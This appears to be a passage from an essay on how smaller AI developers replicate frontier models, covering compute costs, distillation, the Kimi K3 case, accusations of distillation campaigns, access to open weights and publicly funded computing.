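| Boltz-1 | DeepMind's paper | A quarter of AlphaFold 3's | Public protein structures | None | AlphaFold 2's predictions | MIT and two drug companies |
| s1 | OpenAI kept o1's secret | 7 chip-hours | 1,000 questions | Alibaba's | Gemini's reasoning | University researchers |
| DeepCoder | Published reinforcement learning | 32 chips for two and a half weeks | Programming problems | DeepSeek's, built on Alibaba's | R1's, through those weights | The DeepScaleR team and Together AI |

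All eleven successful groups had data, skilled people and somebody to supply the computing. EleutherAI also had all three, but not enough chips for a model the size of GPT-3. Every group except s1's could also work from a published method. OpenAI had kept its method secret, so s1's developers collected reasoning generated by Gemini instead.

Other groups also used one resource to make up for another. The two Leela projects used computing in place of human games, and the OpenFold team used AlphaFold 2's weights to save computing. RoseTTAFold's shortfall suggests that more GPU time could not so easily make up for a missing method.

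Seven of the eleven groups used another developer's weights or outputs. They include four of the five groups that caught up within six months. The fifth, OpenGPT-2, replicated a model that was cheap to train. OpenFold and LAION's CLIP were also among the seven, but they took about two years.

### Computing first, then expertise

In his study for Rethink Priorities, Cottier ranked limited access to computing as the biggest obstacle for developers of GPT-3-like models, followed by a shortage of people with the right machine-learning and engineering skills. He estimates that the average project spent 16 times as much on computing as on salaries, which came to about $1.7 million. The 90% range for that ratio is 3 to 81. Collecting GPT-3's raw training text would have cost only about $660,000.

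The people were harder to find than their salaries suggest. Cottier also thinks skill and money can partly replace each other. He thinks a group with only $2 million for computing, instead of $10 million, would have needed talent and hardware that only the top three to seven AI laboratories had. This makes it less likely that EleutherAI could have replicated GPT-3 for $2 million, the figure implied by its efficiency on the smaller model.

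Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the things that helped, followed by sponsored computing and then open software for training large models. Publicity ranks first because DeepMind and Google already had the chips, data and engineers, but had not realised how useful such a large model would be or how predictably language models improve with size. Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had not published its papers, another developer would have taken six months to discover the same thing, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months. He considers sponsored computing the most important help for groups with little money.

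He also describes a "diffusion cascade", in which the spread of tools, data and smaller models speeds up the spread of a model that its owner keeps private. OpenAI released neither GPT-3 nor the software it had used to divide the model's training among many chips. Nvidia worked out its own methods and published them with its Megatron-LM software. EleutherAI built on that software and released the Pile. Meta then used Megatron-LM and part of the Pile for OPT-175B.

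Cottier rates, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much each kind of release accelerated the process. Software tools get a 5, details accumulated from many papers a 4, and smaller models and datasets a 3 each. A company that wants to slow the process would therefore have to withhold much more than its weights.

Labs can also delay publication. Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months sooner, and DeepMind the Gopher paper nine months sooner. He subtracted about three months for preparing a paper from the time between the end of training and publication, which was seven months for GPT-3 and twelve for Gopher. He has little confidence in the seven-month figure. He thinks both delays slowed other developers significantly but does not estimate by how much.

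### Three ways to make up for less computing

Cottier studied models from 2020 to 2022. In its April 2026 essay, Epoch AI considers whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing can now make up the difference. They could innovate faster, copy the leaders' innovations, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. Each method closes the gap only if it helps the company with less computing more, because a tenfold gap in computing remains tenfold if both sides double their efficiency.

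Of the three, only faster innovation could put a poorer company ahead, but Epoch AI thinks the richer companies probably innovate faster. It notes that OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Developers need computing to test ideas, and some of the best ideas save more in larger runs. The leaders also pay junior researchers more. Those at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice as much as those at DeepSeek after adjusting for living costs. On the other hand, scarcity encourages thrift, and DeepSeek invented GRPO and a more efficient form of attention. A leader may also avoid risky ideas because a failed run costs it much more.

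Copying a result is easier than being first, because researchers talk and change jobs, and a breakthrough shows others that the problem is worth attempting. Epoch AI gives RoseTTAFold and the models that followed o1 as examples. However, a follower that learned a rival's method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months for its own training run, and the leader would keep improving during that time. Rich companies can also learn from smaller groups, by reading DeepSeek's papers or hiring a university's best researchers.

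Epoch AI finds the third approach, distillation, the most promising. MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude, about 25 times as many as DeepSeek used for its distilled models. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation narrows a tenfold gap severalfold but doesn't close it. A leading developer can also withhold its best model or choose its customers.

The leaders may gain a further advantage by running more copies of their best models to speed up their own research. But Epoch AI does not rule out that a poorer company could catch up through a breakthrough as large as reasoning models.

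For most small groups, the computing gap is much larger than tenfold. In late 2025, the largest training runs conducted over the internet used about a thousandth as much computing as frontier runs. Even if distillation made such a run six times as efficient, the remaining gap would be more than 160-fold.

### Kimi K3 as a counterexample

Three months after that essay, Moonshot presented Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Nathan Lambert, who had worked on the Olmo models at the Allen Institute for AI, called it a true frontier model in his newsletter Interconnects. Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Lambert wrote that Moonshot had done this with "far, far fewer resources" and that Chinese laboratories had raised orders of magnitude less capital than their American rivals.

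He gives several possible reasons. Catching up costs less than inventing the next kind of model. Chinese companies had fewer customers to serve, so they could use more of their chips for training. Moonshot also reports that changes to K3's design, data and training made it about 2.5 times as efficient as the company's older model, Kimi K2, though its rivals had been improving their methods too.

K3's third place is consistent with Epoch AI's view that poorer companies can get close to the frontier but probably won't reach it. Lambert thinks copying from American models explains at most a small part of how Moonshot got so close. If he is right, the first two approaches can save more computing than Epoch AI expected.

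Moonshot may also have had more resources than it seemed to. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports a White House claim that the company bought servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which American export controls restrict, and used more of them in Thailand.

K3 is weak evidence about volunteers or university laboratories, because Moonshot has far more computing power than they do and employs full-time researchers. Its success suggests that good execution can offset part of a large disadvantage once a company has enough chips for a very large training run.

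K3 uses a form of attention related to Gated Delta Networks, a design researchers introduced in late 2024. Lambert credits academics with much of the progress on such designs, which reached frontier-scale models in under two years. Academics could contribute an important idea, but using it at full scale required a company's computing power.

### Who may learn from the strongest models

Small groups have relied on published methods since the first copies of AlphaGo Zero. In 2022 Cottier was 70% confident that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would become more secretive about their language models. OpenAI later hid o1's method and reasoning, which fits that forecast. DeepSeek and Moonshot have continued to publish technical details, so groups trying to replicate frontier results now depend more on Chinese companies for this information.

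Model outputs are also becoming harder to get. Moon (2026), in *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, reports that Anthropic offered its Mythos model only to participants in its Project Glasswing. Groups outside such a programme can't buy access to the model in order to distil it.

American companies have also accused rivals of distilling the models they do sell. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it says the laboratories went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying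 with ordinary customers' requests.

Anthropic says it identified the laboratories from internet addresses, request data and, in some cases, information from other companies. It says DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, the kind of text that s1's developers used. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

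The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made broader claims that September in their advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns …* (2026). They also name Alibaba, StepFun and Zhipu, call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' work, and claim that Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. That cannot be right as written, because OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1 came out. This doesn't disprove the general charge, but it is a reason to be careful with the advisory's details.

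Moonshot denied the accusations about K3, according to Antena 3's *Ce este „Kimi K3”, noul model chinez de inteligență artificială*. Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the US claims groundless and said that companies around the world, including American ones, use distillation. Moon's article supports the ministry's point about American companies, since it mentions OpenAI's remark that Elon Musk had admitted training xAI's models on OpenAI's outputs.

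Outside researchers disagree about whether Moonshot used distillation to build K3. In July, before the advisory, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that some researchers saw no good evidence of distillation and some credited Moonshot's own technical work. But The Insider describes an analysis by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. A model could learn to do this from Claude's answers on public web pages, so the analysis doesn't show that Moonshot collected answers from Anthropic.

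The companies have since strengthened their defences. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began sharing information about copying attempts in April 2026. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that new safeguards left distillers with about 90 to 99% less data. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* adds that the safeguards restrict access to Claude's reasoning and that Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts. Anthropic estimated the reduction itself and can count only the copying it detects.

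A university project is much less conspicuous than these campaigns. The s1 team collected 59,029 reasoning traces, about one for every 270 exchanges that Anthropic attributes to the three laboratories. But hiding a model's reasoning affects every user, however few questions they send. The security agencies also recommend subtly altering answers to suspected distillers, which could spoil a small group's training data if the company mistook the group for a distiller.

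Small groups can avoid this by learning from open models, as Open-R1 did. But if Chinese companies do depend on American models' outputs, better defences in the United States will eventually weaken the open models that small groups download.

### Open weights that few can run

The supply of those weights depends on a few companies, whose release plans change. Meta, whose LLaMA models made Alpaca and Vicuna possible, is the clearest example. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay in favour of open models. According to Epoch AI, Meta later reportedly discussed abandoning its largest Llama 4 model for a closed one, planned a closed successor, and then said it would "eventually" offer open versions. Meta released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, in August 2026.

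Other companies have become more open. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek released R1. Alibaba had kept its largest models closed, but in July 2026 it announced that it would publish the weights of Qwen 3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. Xi Jinping publicly committed China to open-source AI that same week. Lambert thinks Chinese companies originally released their weights to attract users and feedback. They might stop if they no longer needed the attention.

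American policy could also restrict access. Lambert quotes an Axios report that the White House had considered letting US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Such a rule would most affect groups that can't run the models themselves and rent access instead.

The newest open models are too large for most small groups to run. K3 takes up about 1.5 terabytes when compressed to 0.54 bytes per weight. Its weights alone would fill 67 gaming cards, costing up to $168,000 in total, under Epoch AI's assumptions about such cards. Llama 2 70B, which Stability AI adapted in 2023, would fit on two cards. Training a model further takes much more memory than running it.

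Using a large open model was relatively cheap in 2022. Cottier estimated that someone could generate 150 million words in a day with BLOOM for about $240 in rented computing, compared with $4,000 for the same output from GPT-3 through OpenAI's paid service. K3 has 16 times as many parameters as BLOOM, though it uses only 16 of its 896 expert subnetworks at a time. Small groups that want to train a model further still need companies to release smaller ones, such as the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that s1 was trained from, which fits on a single gaming graphics card.

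### Computing from governments and donors

Public bodies and donors now supply much more computing than EleutherAI ever had. Marin's donated run would take about 1.75 million H100-hours with the chips running at 40% of full speed, which would be worth $5.3 million at $3 an hour. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to the Allen Institute for AI's work on open models, $75 million of it from the foundation. That is about 15 times what Cottier thought a small experienced team needed to copy GPT-3.

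Governments are also building machines that researchers can apply to use. The British government spent £225 million on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips, which opened fully in 2025. If one project could use all the chips, each at 40% of an H100's full speed, it could finish a run of Marin's size in about 13 days. But many projects share the machine, so a group has to win a large allocation before it can train a model that large.
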